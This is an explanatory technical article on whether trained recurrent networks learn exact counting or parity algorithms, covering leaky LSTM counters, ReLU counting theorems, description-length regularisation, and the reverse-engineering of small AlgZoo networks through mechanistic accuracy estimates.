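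Low-dimensional activity also doesn't show that a trained network has low-rank weights. For example, two tanh units that feed back only onto themselves, with strengths 2 and 0.5, have a weight matrix of rank 2, the highest possible for two units. But without input the second unit always decays to zero, so the activity ends up on a line.

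## Does gradient training find the hand-built solution?

Counting is the best-studied task for which someone has written down exact weights and others have trained networks of the same kind. The network reads n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb, and predicts the next symbol at every step. It can't predict when the a's will stop, but after the first b the rest of the string is determined, because there must be n b's before the string ends. A network that is right for every n needs a different state for every count, so no machine with finitely many states can do this task.

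### An LSTM that counts

An LSTM, one of the gated architectures from the sentiment studies, can count with a single memory cell. The cell's value c changes according to

c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·g.

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value remains, and the input gate i sets how much of the new value g enters. Each gate is the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) of a weighted input z, so it lies between 0 and 1, while g lies between −1 and 1.

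In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav described how to turn this into a counter. Both gates stay at 1, and g is +1 for every a and −1 for every b. For aaabbb, the cell holds 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In 2024, Lan and colleagues used this method to build a complete network with three memory cells, one for the count and two that hold a constant 1. An output gate passes on one cell at a time depending on the current symbol, so the output layer can distinguish the start, the a's, the b's with some a's still unmatched, and a count of zero.

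A sigmoid never reaches 1, but Lan and colleagues gave the open gates an input of 127, which brings them within about 10⁻⁵⁵ of it. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the gate rounds to exactly 1 for any input above about 17, so the weight has to be large but its exact value doesn't matter.

### What a small leak does

Suppose that the forget gate is slightly below 1 and everything else is perfect. After n a's, the cell holds

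1 + f + f² + … + f^(n−1) = (1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f).

During the b's, this value shrinks by a factor of fⁿ, while the b's subtract (1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f) in total. The final count should be zero, but it is

fⁿ(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f) − (1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f) = −(1 − fⁿ)²/(1 − f).

For a small leak, the error is roughly −n²(1 − f), so doubling the string's length quadruples it. With 1 − f = 0.0001, the final count is off by 0.04 at n = 21, by half a count near n = 71, and by 194 at n = 1,500.

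The mistake appears one step before the end. After n − 1 b's the count should be 1, but the leak has lowered it by almost the same amount. If the network treats anything below ½ as zero, it predicts the end of the string one b too early.

Training on short strings does little to remove such a leak. An error of 0.04 hardly affects the output, and the derivative used to adjust the gate's input contains the factor f(1 − f), which is also about 0.0001 here. This factor shrinks as the gate approaches 1, so training moves the gate more slowly.

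### What 3,360 trained LSTMs did

Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs of the same size as their hand-built one. They varied the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalty on large weights, the rule for stopping early, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. With five random seeds, this gave 3,360 runs. They chose the network with the lowest loss on validation strings and tested it on every n from 1 to 1,500.

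The best trained network made correct predictions up to n = 72. At n = 73 it predicted the end one b too early, as the leaky counter did. Its accuracy over the whole test was 77.3%, against 100% for the hand-built network, although both had a training loss of 0.358.

The equal losses are less surprising given how little long strings affected them. At each step, a string had a 70% chance of gaining another a and b, so even a perfect predictor has an average loss of about 0.36 per symbol, because it can't know when the a's will stop. The longest training string had n = 21, and only about one string in 200 billion would have n of 73 or more. The validation strings went up to n = 71, but Lan and colleagues weighted them by their probability, so a mistake at n = 71 counted about 40 million times less than one at n = 22.

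The 77.3% is the share of steps predicted correctly, not strings. It covers every prediction after the first b, including the end of the string. A network that always predicted another b would score 99.87%, because it would miss only the last step of each string. If the trained network failed at every n above 72, as the description of its errors suggests, it got fewer than 5% of the 1,500 strings completely right.

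One of the trained network's memory cells behaves like an imperfect counter. It rises during the a's without reaching 73, and it falls slightly below zero near the end. The calculation with f = 0.9999 is an illustration, not a measurement of this network. A single counter with that leak would be right at about 91% of the test's steps, so the trained network must also go wrong in some other way, or leak more on long strings. Lan and colleagues couldn't tell what the network's other two cells contribute.

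Earlier experiments had similar results. Lan and colleagues report that the LSTMs trained by Weiss and colleagues in 2018 began to fail at n = 256. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) also found that LSTMs miscounted on strings much longer than those in training, and that standard training did not saturate the gates as exact counting requires.

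### Penalties on weights and description length

The penalty on large weights took two forms. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. Lan and colleagues calculated the resulting objectives for both networks and for others around them. The lowest values they found near each network were as follows, where lower is better:

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
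|---|---|---|
| Loss only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Loss + 0.1 × L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| Loss + 0.1 × L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Both penalties are much lower for the trained network than for the hand-built one. The L2 penalty is also lower for a neighbour of the hand-built network that scores 99.87%, exactly what a network gets if it never predicts the end.

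The designers of the hand-built network chose 127 where 18 would have been enough, which exaggerates the gap between the two networks. With 18, the absolute values of the hand-built network's weights would add up to about 440 instead of 2,500. The trained network's total is about 163, so it would still have the smaller penalty. Making the penalty 1,000 times weaker wouldn't put the hand-built network ahead either, because the losses themselves are almost identical.

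Description length instead measures simplicity as the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to write down the data with the network's help. The second part is the usual loss, since a symbol that the network predicts confidently takes few bits. For the first part, Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. The fraction ⅖ takes 13 bits, while 371/998 takes 41. L1 and L2 penalties would be lower for 371/998 because it is slightly smaller. Under description length, a large whole number such as 127 takes few bits, but the many digits in which a trained network can store accidental details of its training data add to the total.

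By this measure the hand-built network is the better of the two, and Lan and colleagues found no better network near it. Their search is limited evidence, because it covered only two-dimensional slices of a space with about 100 weights, trying 51 values in each of two random directions. Also, almost any random step turns simple fractions into complicated ones, so any network with simple weights would tend to look like a minimum, whether or not it counts correctly. The comparison between the two networks is better evidence, but it covers only those two, and there could still be networks with shorter descriptions that count wrongly.

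### A theorem about every ReLU counter

The LSTM experiment can't rule out that a different training run would have found an exact counter. For a single ReLU unit, a theorem specifies exactly what training would have to find to produce one. In *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023) study a unit that reads brackets. Its value h becomes max(0, Uh + a) after an opening bracket and max(0, Uh + b) after a closing one. h should be zero exactly when every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. Extra closing brackets don't matter, because h can't go below zero.

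They prove that the unit counts correctly on all strings if and only if a > 0, b = −a and U = 1. These conditions are clearly sufficient, since the unit then adds a for each opening bracket and subtracts a for each closing one. To see that they are necessary, consider a few kinds of string:

- After one opening bracket the value must be positive, so a > 0. After a single closing bracket it must be zero, so b ≤ 0. After two opening brackets the value is a(1 + U), which must be positive, so U > −1.
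- After n opening and n closing brackets, the value is (aUⁿ + b)(1 + U + … + U^(n−1)), or zero if that is negative. If U were above 1, aUⁿ would eventually outweigh b and the value would be positive, although every bracket has a partner.
- After n opening and n − 1 closing brackets, the value must be positive. If U were between −1 and 1, the contribution of the opening brackets would fade and the value would approach b/(1 − U), which is zero or negative. So U must be 1.
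- With U = 1, one matched pair must give zero, so a + b ≤ 0. But n opening and n − 1 closing brackets must give a positive value for every n, which requires a + b ≥ 0. So b = −a.

With a = 1 and b = −1, the expression for n matched pairs is the LSTM's leak formula with U in place of f. In a trained unit, a b slightly smaller in magnitude than a can also mask the leak. With U = 0.9999, a = 1 and b = −0.998, the count ends almost exactly at zero for n = 20 and is never off by more than about 0.01 for shorter strings. At n = 100, the unclipped count is off by 0.8. Training on short strings can therefore favor weights whose two errors cancel on those strings but not on longer ones.

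El-Naggar and colleagues varied U and a around the correct values and found that the loss was lowest at other values, both for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting symbols. They then trained units on strings of up to 50 brackets, starting from either random or correct weights. The table shows the average share of strings on which the unit was right at every step.

| Unit | Training strings | 52–100 brackets | 1,000 brackets |
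|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights, no training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random start, squared error | 91.6% | 62.4% | 0.4% |
| Correct start, squared error | 95.2% | 76.1% | 1.2% |
| Correct start, cross-entropy | 100% | 95.5% | 2.9% |

The random-start row includes only the 12 of 35 runs that converged. No trained unit met the conditions exactly, and training damaged units that had met them at the start. Some of this damage could come from large training steps. With the training method used and a learning rate of 0.01, early steps change each weight by about 0.01, but an error of only 0.0001 in U already matters on long strings. Smaller steps wouldn't help, though, if the loss is lowest at weights that don't meet the conditions.

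Long strings are a hard test only if the count gets large. El-Naggar and colleagues trained and tested units on strings with many surplus closing brackets, and every unit that converged from a random start was right on all the strings of about 1,000 brackets. The largest count in those strings averaged only about 7. On strings with long runs of opening brackets, the units trained with squared error were right 46% of the time.

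Training usually fails to find a counting solution even without the ReLU. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a single linear unit to count, and finds that trained linear units generally don't meet them.

### Starting from a perfect network

If an exact solution were a minimum that random starts failed to reach, training that started there would stay there. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* by starting from perfect networks for three tasks: the a's and b's, the same task with an equal number of c's at the end, and matching brackets. Their learning rate was 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than in the ReLU experiment.

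The weights moved away from the perfect solution in every case, with an L1 penalty, with an L2 penalty and with none. For the a's and b's, the encoded weights grew from 274 bits to more than 5,500, so training had replaced simple fractions with complicated ones. The results on test strings changed much less:

| Task | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
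| a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Brackets | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The figures show how far the test loss was above the best possible value. Without a penalty, the loss on the training strings fell below that of the perfect network, because the frequencies in a random sample differ slightly from the true probabilities. If the true probability of stopping at a given point is 30% but slightly more of the training strings stop there, a network can lower its training loss by learning the higher frequency.

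Training therefore does move networks away from exact solutions, but these figures don't show that the networks lost the ability to count. Abudy and colleagues weighted test strings by their probability, so a failure at n = 73 would have almost no effect on the result. They also used only one random seed and one penalty strength, which was high.

The same test wasn't possible with description length, because it jumps when a weight changes from one fraction to another and so has no useful derivative for gradient training to follow. The evidence for description length comes instead from genetic search, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score best.

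Lan, Geyer and colleagues used this method in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), starting from 125,000 random networks and running up to 25,000 rounds of changes. From only 100 training strings, the search found a network for the a's and b's that they could prove correct for every n. Their best gradient-trained network scored 99.8%, the same score a network would get on that test by always predicting another b.

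That comparison changes both the objective and the search method. Abudy and colleagues separated them by running the same genetic search with different objectives, starting from perfect networks and changing only the weights. For the a's and b's, every objective ended within 0.2% of the best possible test loss. The objectives differed more on strings with two kinds of brackets, where a network has to remember which kind was opened last. There the gap from the best possible loss was 0.0% with description length, 2.8% with L1, 11.2% with L2 and 19.5% with no penalty apart from a limit on the network's size.

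Minimizing description length can also select a wrong network. When the search could change the architecture as well, it replaced the perfect network for two kinds of brackets, which takes 579 bits to encode, with one that takes 327. The new network's test loss was 2.0% above the best possible value, but it needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so the total description was about 243 bits shorter. With about 29 times as much training data, the perfect network would have the shorter total description.

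### Counting by shrinking and expanding

A network can also count without an additive counter. In *A Recurrent Neural Network that Learns to Count*, Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) analysed small trained networks with bounded units as dynamical systems. In the counting solution they describe, the state moves towards a fixed point while the network reads a's and away from a fixed point while it reads b's.

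A network can count with a single number x. It starts at x = 1, halves x for every a and doubles it for every b. For aaabbb, x goes through ½, ¼, ⅛, ¼, ½ and 1, and the network predicts the end when x rises above ¾. The fixed point x = 0 is attracting when the input is held at a (eigenvalue ½) and repelling when it is held at b (eigenvalue 2). The distance from this fixed point encodes the count, so the network depends on its attractor but never settles there.

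The additive counter has no fixed point for either symbol because its value changes by 1 at every step. A search for fixed points would find none, or, if the forget gate were 0.9999, would find one at a count of 10,000, far beyond anything the network encounters. Someone who expected the additive design could therefore misunderstand a network that shrinks and expands its state, and someone who expected shrinking and expanding could misunderstand an additive counter.

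The two counters also fail differently. If noise shifts x by one millionth after the last a, the error doubles with every b and reaches 0.26 after 18 of them, which is enough to change the answer. In an additive counter without a leak, the same error stays at one millionth. The expansion must also undo the shrinking exactly. If every b multiplies x by 1.98 instead of 2, the network first misses the end at n = 29. An additive counter avoids these problems but needs a value that can grow without limit. El-Naggar and colleagues cite Weiss and colleagues' result that networks with bounded activations can't count indefinitely at finite precision, while LSTMs and ReLU networks can.

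### When training does find an exact machine

In all these counting experiments, gradient training found approximate solutions. It can do better on streaming parity, the task from the first section of telling whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of 1s. A two-state machine solves this task by keeping its state after a 0 and switching after a 1.

We can also build a network for parity from two ReLU units. If h is the current parity and x the next symbol, the new parity is |h − x|, which equals max(0, h − x) + max(0, x − h). The formula is exact, but the network doesn't correct errors in h. If h has drifted to 1.05, it stays there after a 0 and becomes 0.05 after a 1, so repeated noise would slowly add up.

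van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network of 100 ReLU units on all sequences of up to ten symbols, without any penalty on the weights. It then worked on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. The loss on long sequences stayed high at first and then fell for all lengths at the same moment.

To see what had changed, they extracted a finite-state machine from the network after each pass through the data. Every input sequence leaves the network in some state. They treated two states as one if they were closer than 1% of the typical spread of the states, and recorded which state each one led to after a 0 or a 1. Early in training, the machine had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a full tree with a separate state for each training sequence, which amounts to memorising the answers. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states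 began to merge. Once every transition led to a state already in the machine, the machine was finite and the network worked at every length they tested.

Nothing in the training error directly rewards merging. Van Rossem and Saxe explain it by continuity. Suppose two sequences should always lead to the same outputs from now on, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the state of the other sequence closer to it then brings the outputs closer to the correct ones. In their simplified model, the squared distance between two such states ends up at

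D − kNS/D,

or at zero if this is negative. D is the initial squared distance, S is the average squared difference between the network's initial predictions for the two sequences, N is the number of continuations in the training data, and k is the speed at which the states learn relative to the outputs. More data therefore makes merging more likely. If the two sequences require different outputs after some continuation, the model predicts that their states stay apart.

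The experiments fit this well. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged had the same future outputs. Merging also required small starting weights. When the researchers varied these weights and the amount of data, accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% at a sharp boundary. The networks that stayed at chance fitted their training data perfectly but had learned only the tree. Gradient training therefore does not always solve parity exactly.

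The learned machine also had many more states than the two a designer would use, because some equivalent states never merged. A standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state machine. This is consistent with Casey's theorem, which allows several regions of state space for each state of the smallest machine. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results with tanh units and on randomly generated machines with up to seven states.

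Other researchers have extracted exact descriptions of networks without watching them train. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use an algorithm that tests whether the network accepts particular strings, builds a finite-state machine, and refines it when it finds a string that the two classify differently. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turn trained networks into short Python programs by looking for whole numbers or bits encoded in the states and then searching for formulas that connect them. Their method produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. On the other 30, the network may still have learned an exact algorithm that the method missed.

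### Do attractors explain the difference?

Parity needs only a finite memory, which attractors can hold. If each step shrinks small errors, a network that makes the right transitions once can keep making them forever. Its weights can also be slightly off, as in the one-bit memory. An exact ReLU counter doesn't tolerate such errors in its weights. Its count must be able to take infinitely many values, and U, like the feedback weight of an exact line attractor, must equal a single value that training is unlikely to reach.

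Genetic search over fractions fits this explanation, since 1 is one of the simplest values it can try. The LSTM doesn't fit it as well. In 32-bit arithmetic, any sufficiently large gate input gives an exact counter, so the weights don't need to be precise, yet none of the 3,360 runs produced a network known to count exactly. This is probably because making the gate inputs that large barely reduces the loss on short strings.

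The two tasks also differ in how much of the machine the training data covers. Sequences of at most two symbols cover both states and all four transitions of the parity machine. For counting, training strings of any length leave out larger counts that the network never had to represent. Van Rossem and Saxe measured distances between states rather than eigenvalues, so their results don't show how strongly the parity network corrects errors, or whether that correction is why it worked on long sequences.

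Counting modulo 50 could help distinguish the two explanations. It needs only 50 states, which attractors could hold, but training sequences of 20 symbols would never reach most of them.

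## Does rebuilding a trained network by hand show that it was understood?

The counting experiments started from a design and tested whether training would find it. We can also start from a trained network, work out what it does, and write new weights based on the findings. Even if the rebuilt network solves the task, the analysis may still be wrong.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) lets us check this on networks of three sizes. AlgZoo is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. According to *Returning to ARC*, the organisation wants to use mechanistic explanations of neural networks to detect and address misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jacob Hilton, who wrote the post introducing AlgZoo, argues that researchers have put too little effort into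 fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partially understanding enormous ones. The largest AlgZoo network that his group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The group also closely studied a network with 432 weights, the next size it examined in depth, but did not manage to explain it fully.

### A network with ten weights

All three networks read a sequence of numbers, one per step, and must give the position of the second-largest, counting from 0. They use ReLU units without constant terms, so the state follows

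h(t+1) = max(0, Wh(t) + wx(t)),

starting from zero. After the last number, the output weights turn the state into one score per position, and the highest score is the network's answer. A network with d units that reads n numbers has d + d² + nd weights. The smallest has two units and reads two numbers, so it has ten weights and only needs to find the smaller number.

The hand-built version has input weights 1 and −1, recurrent weights with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and output weights with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If it reads 0.3 and then 1.2, the first number puts the state at (0.3, 0). At the second step, the recurrent weights contribute (−0.3, 0.3) and the input contributes (1.2, −1.2), for a total of (0.9, −0.9). The ReLU turns this into (0.9, 0), and the scores are (0.9, −0.9). The network outputs position 0, which is correct. For any two numbers, the scores are (x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁),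 so the network is correct whenever the numbers differ.

The trained network makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 sequences when the inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution. To find out why, the researchers first rescaled its units. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's answers, so they could set the input weights to 1 and −1. The recurrent weight matrix then has rows (−p, q) and (r, −s), where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1.

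Let Δ be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. It equals −Uh₁ + Vh₂, where U and V are positive numbers that come from the output weights. If x₀ is positive, the first step gives the state (x₀, 0), and there are three possibilities for the second step:

- If x₁ is below px₀, only the second unit is active, and Δ = V(rx₀ − x₁). This is positive, so the network correctly chooses position 1.
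- If x₁ is above rx₀, only the first unit is active, and Δ = −U(x₁ − px₀). This is negative, so it correctly chooses position 0.
- If x₁ lies in between, both units are active, and Δ = (Up + Vr)x₀ − (U + V)x₁. The answer changes at exactly x₁ = x₀ only if Up + Vr = U + V.

A negative x₀ gives three more regions of the same kind. The network can therefore make mistakes only in the two middle regions, and only if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ differ. In the trained network they differ by at most about one part in 2,048. If x₀ has the larger coefficient, for example, the network gives the wrong answer when x₀ is 1 and x₁ is 1.0003, because its answer doesn't switch until x₁ reaches about 1.0005.

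We can also use this to calculate how often the network makes mistakes. In a plot of x₁ against x₀, its boundary differs from the correct diagonal by an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is the total of these two angles, about 1/2,048 of a radian, divided by 2π. This is about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

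The researchers designed the exact network from this analysis, setting p, q, r and s to 1 so that the middle regions shrink to nothing. A network with p = s = 0.5, q = r = 1.5 and the same output weights has wide middle regions, but their coefficients match exactly, so it also gets every answer right. If the two networks read 1 and then 1.2, the first ends in the state (0.2, 0) and the second in (0.7, 0.3). The hand-built network's perfect score therefore doesn't show which of them the trained network resembles. The better evidence for the analysis is that it predicted how often the trained network fails, since the rebuilt network has no failures to explain.

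### Estimating accuracy without running the network

The Alignment Research Center defines explanation by this kind of calculation. In its view, explaining why a trained network performs well requires a *mechanistic estimate*, a number for the network's performance deduced from its structure and not from its results on examples. The organisation's earlier *max of k writeup* (2024) looked at a similar problem for a small attention-based model.

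A mechanistic estimate can be poor. If a network has to choose between ten positions, we could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. The researchers therefore compare mechanistic estimates with random sampling, which means running the network on random sequences and counting the correct answers. For the same amount of computation, the mechanistic estimate's mean squared error should be no higher than that of sampling. For the ten-weight network, a handful of operations gives an estimate that would take tens of thousands of samples to match.

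For the 432-weight network, sampling is much harder to beat. The network's accuracy is 95.3%, and one run takes about 2,900 multiplications. Estimating that accuracy from 1,000 sequences therefore takes about 2.9 million multiplications, with a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate with the same budget would need an error at least as small.

Someone could also match a single network's accuracy by luck, for example by always guessing 95%. To prevent this, the researchers add enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then average the squared error over many noisy copies. They think averaging over networks trained from different random starts is better, but it takes more compute.

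The researchers require more than beating sampling before they call a network fully understood. They use *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much about the network's success remains a coincidence. A yes-or-no check with even odds adds one bit, and a match with a one in 2,048 chance adds 11 bits. The total is the surprise in the facts that the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the accuracy given the explanation. Stopping at the 10% guess adds almost nothing to the first part but leaves a great deal in the second, because 95.3% accuracy is then very surprising.

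We then compare the total with the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For instance, if about one random set of weights in 2⁴⁰ performed as well as the trained network, training would have supplied about 40 bits. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is no more than the number of bits training supplied.

For the ten-weight network, the researchers counted as follows:

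| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude | 4 |
| Which number has the larger coefficient in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Whether the coefficients match to one part in 2,048 in both middle regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

These checks leave almost no surprise, because the error rate follows from them. Four of the bits look avoidable, since the formulas for the outer regions show that the third check follows from the second. But the exact total matters little, because nobody has measured how many bits training supplied. The researchers say only that 40 is plausible, since training probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal.

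Checking every region works here because there are only six. With 16 units that can each be on or off at each of ten steps, there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Many of these can't occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps. A region-by-region explanation would soon take more bits to write down than the weights, and more computation than sampling.

### From 32 weights to 432

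The 32-weight network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, so that one calculation could cover several similar cases. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which treat different symmetries as exact and need different amounts of computation, and found they could roughly match sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but are less sure than they are about the smaller one.

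They also used their analysis to build an improved version of the network by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time. So on at least 1.49% of sequences, the rebuilt network is right and the trained one is wrong. A faithful copy would make most of the same mistakes. The analysis could still be right, but the evidence for it comes from the accuracy estimates, not the better network.

The 432-weight network has 16 units and reads ten numbers. Here the researchers looked for units that compute something recognisable, and found that units 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit. After rescaling and rounding the weights, their updates are

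- unit 2: max(0, h₂ + h₄)
- unit 4: max(0, x − h₂ − h₄).

Unit 2 takes the sum of its own and unit 4's old values, and unit 4 takes the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds that sum. Their new values always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if no number has been positive.

Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 becomes max(0, h₂ + h₄ − x), which is the largest number so far minus the latest one. Unit 6 becomes max(0, h₂ − x), which is the same quantity if we ignore the second-latest number. Unit 1 becomes max(0, h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ − x), which ignores the third-latest number instead. The researchers call the maxima in units 6 and 1 leave-one-out maxima. If the network reads 0.5, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7, the rounded weights give these values:

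| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

In the last row, unit 7 holds 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.3, while unit 1 leaves out the 2.0 and holds 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. Since leaving out the 2.0 lowers the value, 2.0 must be the largest number, and the drop of 0.8 is its lead over the second-largest.

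The researchers extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time, which shows that a network organised around these features can do the task well. But the hand-built network has 22 units, and 726 weights if fully connected, so it doesn't show that the method fits into the trained network's 16 units. Even the weakest of the five claims about hand-built networks, that the architecture can represent the solution, therefore remains open for the trained architecture.

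The difference in size also means that at least six units of the hand-built network have no counterpart of their own in the trained one. The researchers could not match most of the trained network's units to anything in their design. The five units they had explained have fairly sparse connections, while most of the other 11 are more densely connected. The trained network is also wrong on at least 3.7% of sequences that the hand-built one gets right, so the design leaves out whatever causes those mistakes.

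The leave-one-out maxima also can't be the whole method. Each maximum is the largest number, except the one that leaves out the largest, which is the second-largest. The ten maxima therefore give the two largest values and the position of the largest, but not the position of the second-largest, which is the answer. Both networks must get that position from something else in their state.

The researchers also had not dealt with errors from rounding the weights, which an estimate of the accuracy has to account for. If the pair storing the largest number kept only 97% of it at each step, 76% would be left after nine steps. The largest of ten Gaussian numbers averages 1.54 and the second-largest averages 1.00. An early maximum of 1.54 would shrink to 1.17 and could easily fall below a later number that is smaller than 1.54.

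They therefore consider their explanation incomplete, and challenge others to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. AlgZoo includes five more networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starts, and a good method should also work on those. The researchers would regard success as a major breakthrough, though easier to achieve than full understanding.

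### Is this standard too high?

One could object that an explanation can be useful long before it gives an accurate number. For example, the formulas for the five units already suggest that the network will struggle when most of the numbers are negative, because the stored maximum cannot fall below zero. About 1.1% of sequences of ten Gaussian numbers contain fewer than two positive ones. In those sequences, the stored maxima don't show the value of the second-largest number, which may explain much of the hand-built network's remaining 1% of errors. Someone who wants to know where the network is unreliable can test this prediction without first estimating the overall accuracy.

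Comparison with sampling is also a strange test of understanding, because sampling this network takes so little compute. An analysis could identify every unit's role correctly and still do worse than a few thousand runs. Most explanations in biology or engineering would fail an equivalent test.

On the other hand, the standard exposes gaps that a plausible description can hide. If a description says that unit 2 "approximately" stores the maximum, only a calculation can show whether the approximation is good enough to explain 95.3% accuracy. The Alignment Research Center also wants numbers because it hopes to estimate the probability of failures too rare for sampling to find, and it says that even partial success at this could be useful.

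An accurate estimate also wouldn't guarantee what most people mean by understanding. An algorithm could process the weights and return 95.3% without describing the network's method. The researchers accept this, and call their approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. Their standard is a reasonable test of whether an explanation is complete, but it is too strict for judging whether an analysis has found anything true.

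### What readers found in the larger network

Several readers took up the challenge. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, one of them fitted a formula to the recurrent input of units 1, 6, 7 and 8:

a(δ)M + b(δ) max(S, 0).

Here M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since M arrived. Each unit has its own coefficients a and b, which depend on δ. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these inputs, but only about 95% in some subsets.

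This agrees well with the formulas for the rounded weights. Unit 7 should always receive M. Unit 6 should receive S if M has just arrived, and M otherwise, because the pair's older value does not yet include the new maximum. Unit 1 should receive S if M arrived one step earlier. The fit supports these three roles with measured activity and adds unit 8, which the post did not explain. It describes what the units receive but not how the weights produce it. The reader also pointed out that ten units remained unexamined and that it was still unclear how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

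Another reader, Martin Keane, set all the inputs to zero except the two largest, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The trained network can therefore handle any pair of numbers in any two positions, and its 4.7% error rate must come from interference by the other eight inputs. Removing almost any single unit greatly reduced the accuracy, so an explanation of the network has to account for the 11 densely connected units.

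Keane found that the state spirals after a large number arrives, and that the output weights convert the state's angle into a position. If the state turned by 30 degrees per step, an angle of 120 degrees at the end would mean that the number had arrived four steps earlier. The angle could supply the information that the leave-one-out maxima lack. The spiral has nearly the same shape whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. A shift in the state, about a quarter as large, distinguishes the two cases by raising the score of the second-largest number's position and lowering that of the largest.

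Hilton asked in reply whether this could become a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the relationships from the weights instead of observing them in the network's activity. Analyzing two isolated numbers would give an estimate of 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. That is about the typical error from measuring accuracy on only 20 sequences. A better estimate would have to include the interference.

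### Why a product of steps works better than a fixed point

In response, Keane used the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active. Let D(t) be a matrix that preserves the values of the units active at step t and sets the rest to zero. If no further input arrives, each step multiplies the state by D(t)W, so the product of these matrices describes how the state changes from the second of the two numbers to the end of the sequence. He found that the pattern of active units was fairly stable after a large number, which makes this method practical.

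The standard search for fixed points suits this network less well because it holds the input constant, and if all ten numbers are the same, there is no second-largest number. Holding the input at zero would show how the network behaves after the numbers stop, but the network has to produce its answer immediately after the tenth number, when its state may still be moving along the spiral.

The lack of constant terms causes another problem. If we multiply all the inputs by 2, every state and score doubles. Similarly, every positive multiple of a fixed point at zero input is also a fixed point, so only the origin can be an isolated fixed point. At the origin, every unit is at the corner of its ReLU, where the slope changes from 0 to 1, so the network has no single Jacobian for linearising around it.

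Fixed points are still useful for parts of the network. With zero input, the rounded weights for units 2 and 4 leave every state (m, 0) with m ≥ 0 unchanged. These states form a line attractor, like the ones in the integration networks, and it stores the largest number. This explains how the two units hold a value, but not how the other units turn a sequence of values into a position.

Eigenvalues from single steps can also be misleading when the active units change. Take two ReLU units whose recurrent weights have rows (−0.1, 2) and (2, −0.1), and start them at (1, 0). The next two states are (0, 2) and (4, 0). Only one unit is active after each step, and the matrix for either step has eigenvalues of 0 and −0.1, so one would expect activity to disappear almost at once. But the product of the two matrices has an eigenvalue of 4, which matches the state's fourfold growth over the two steps.

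For the 432-weight network, Keane calculated a separate product for every pair of positions. The largest eigenvalue of each product had a magnitude between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when that number came second. The network therefore behaves quite differently for the two orders, even though the spirals look alike. The products cover different numbers of steps, so these figures are not growth rates per step. A factor of 2.91 over eight steps, for example, is only about 1.14 per step.

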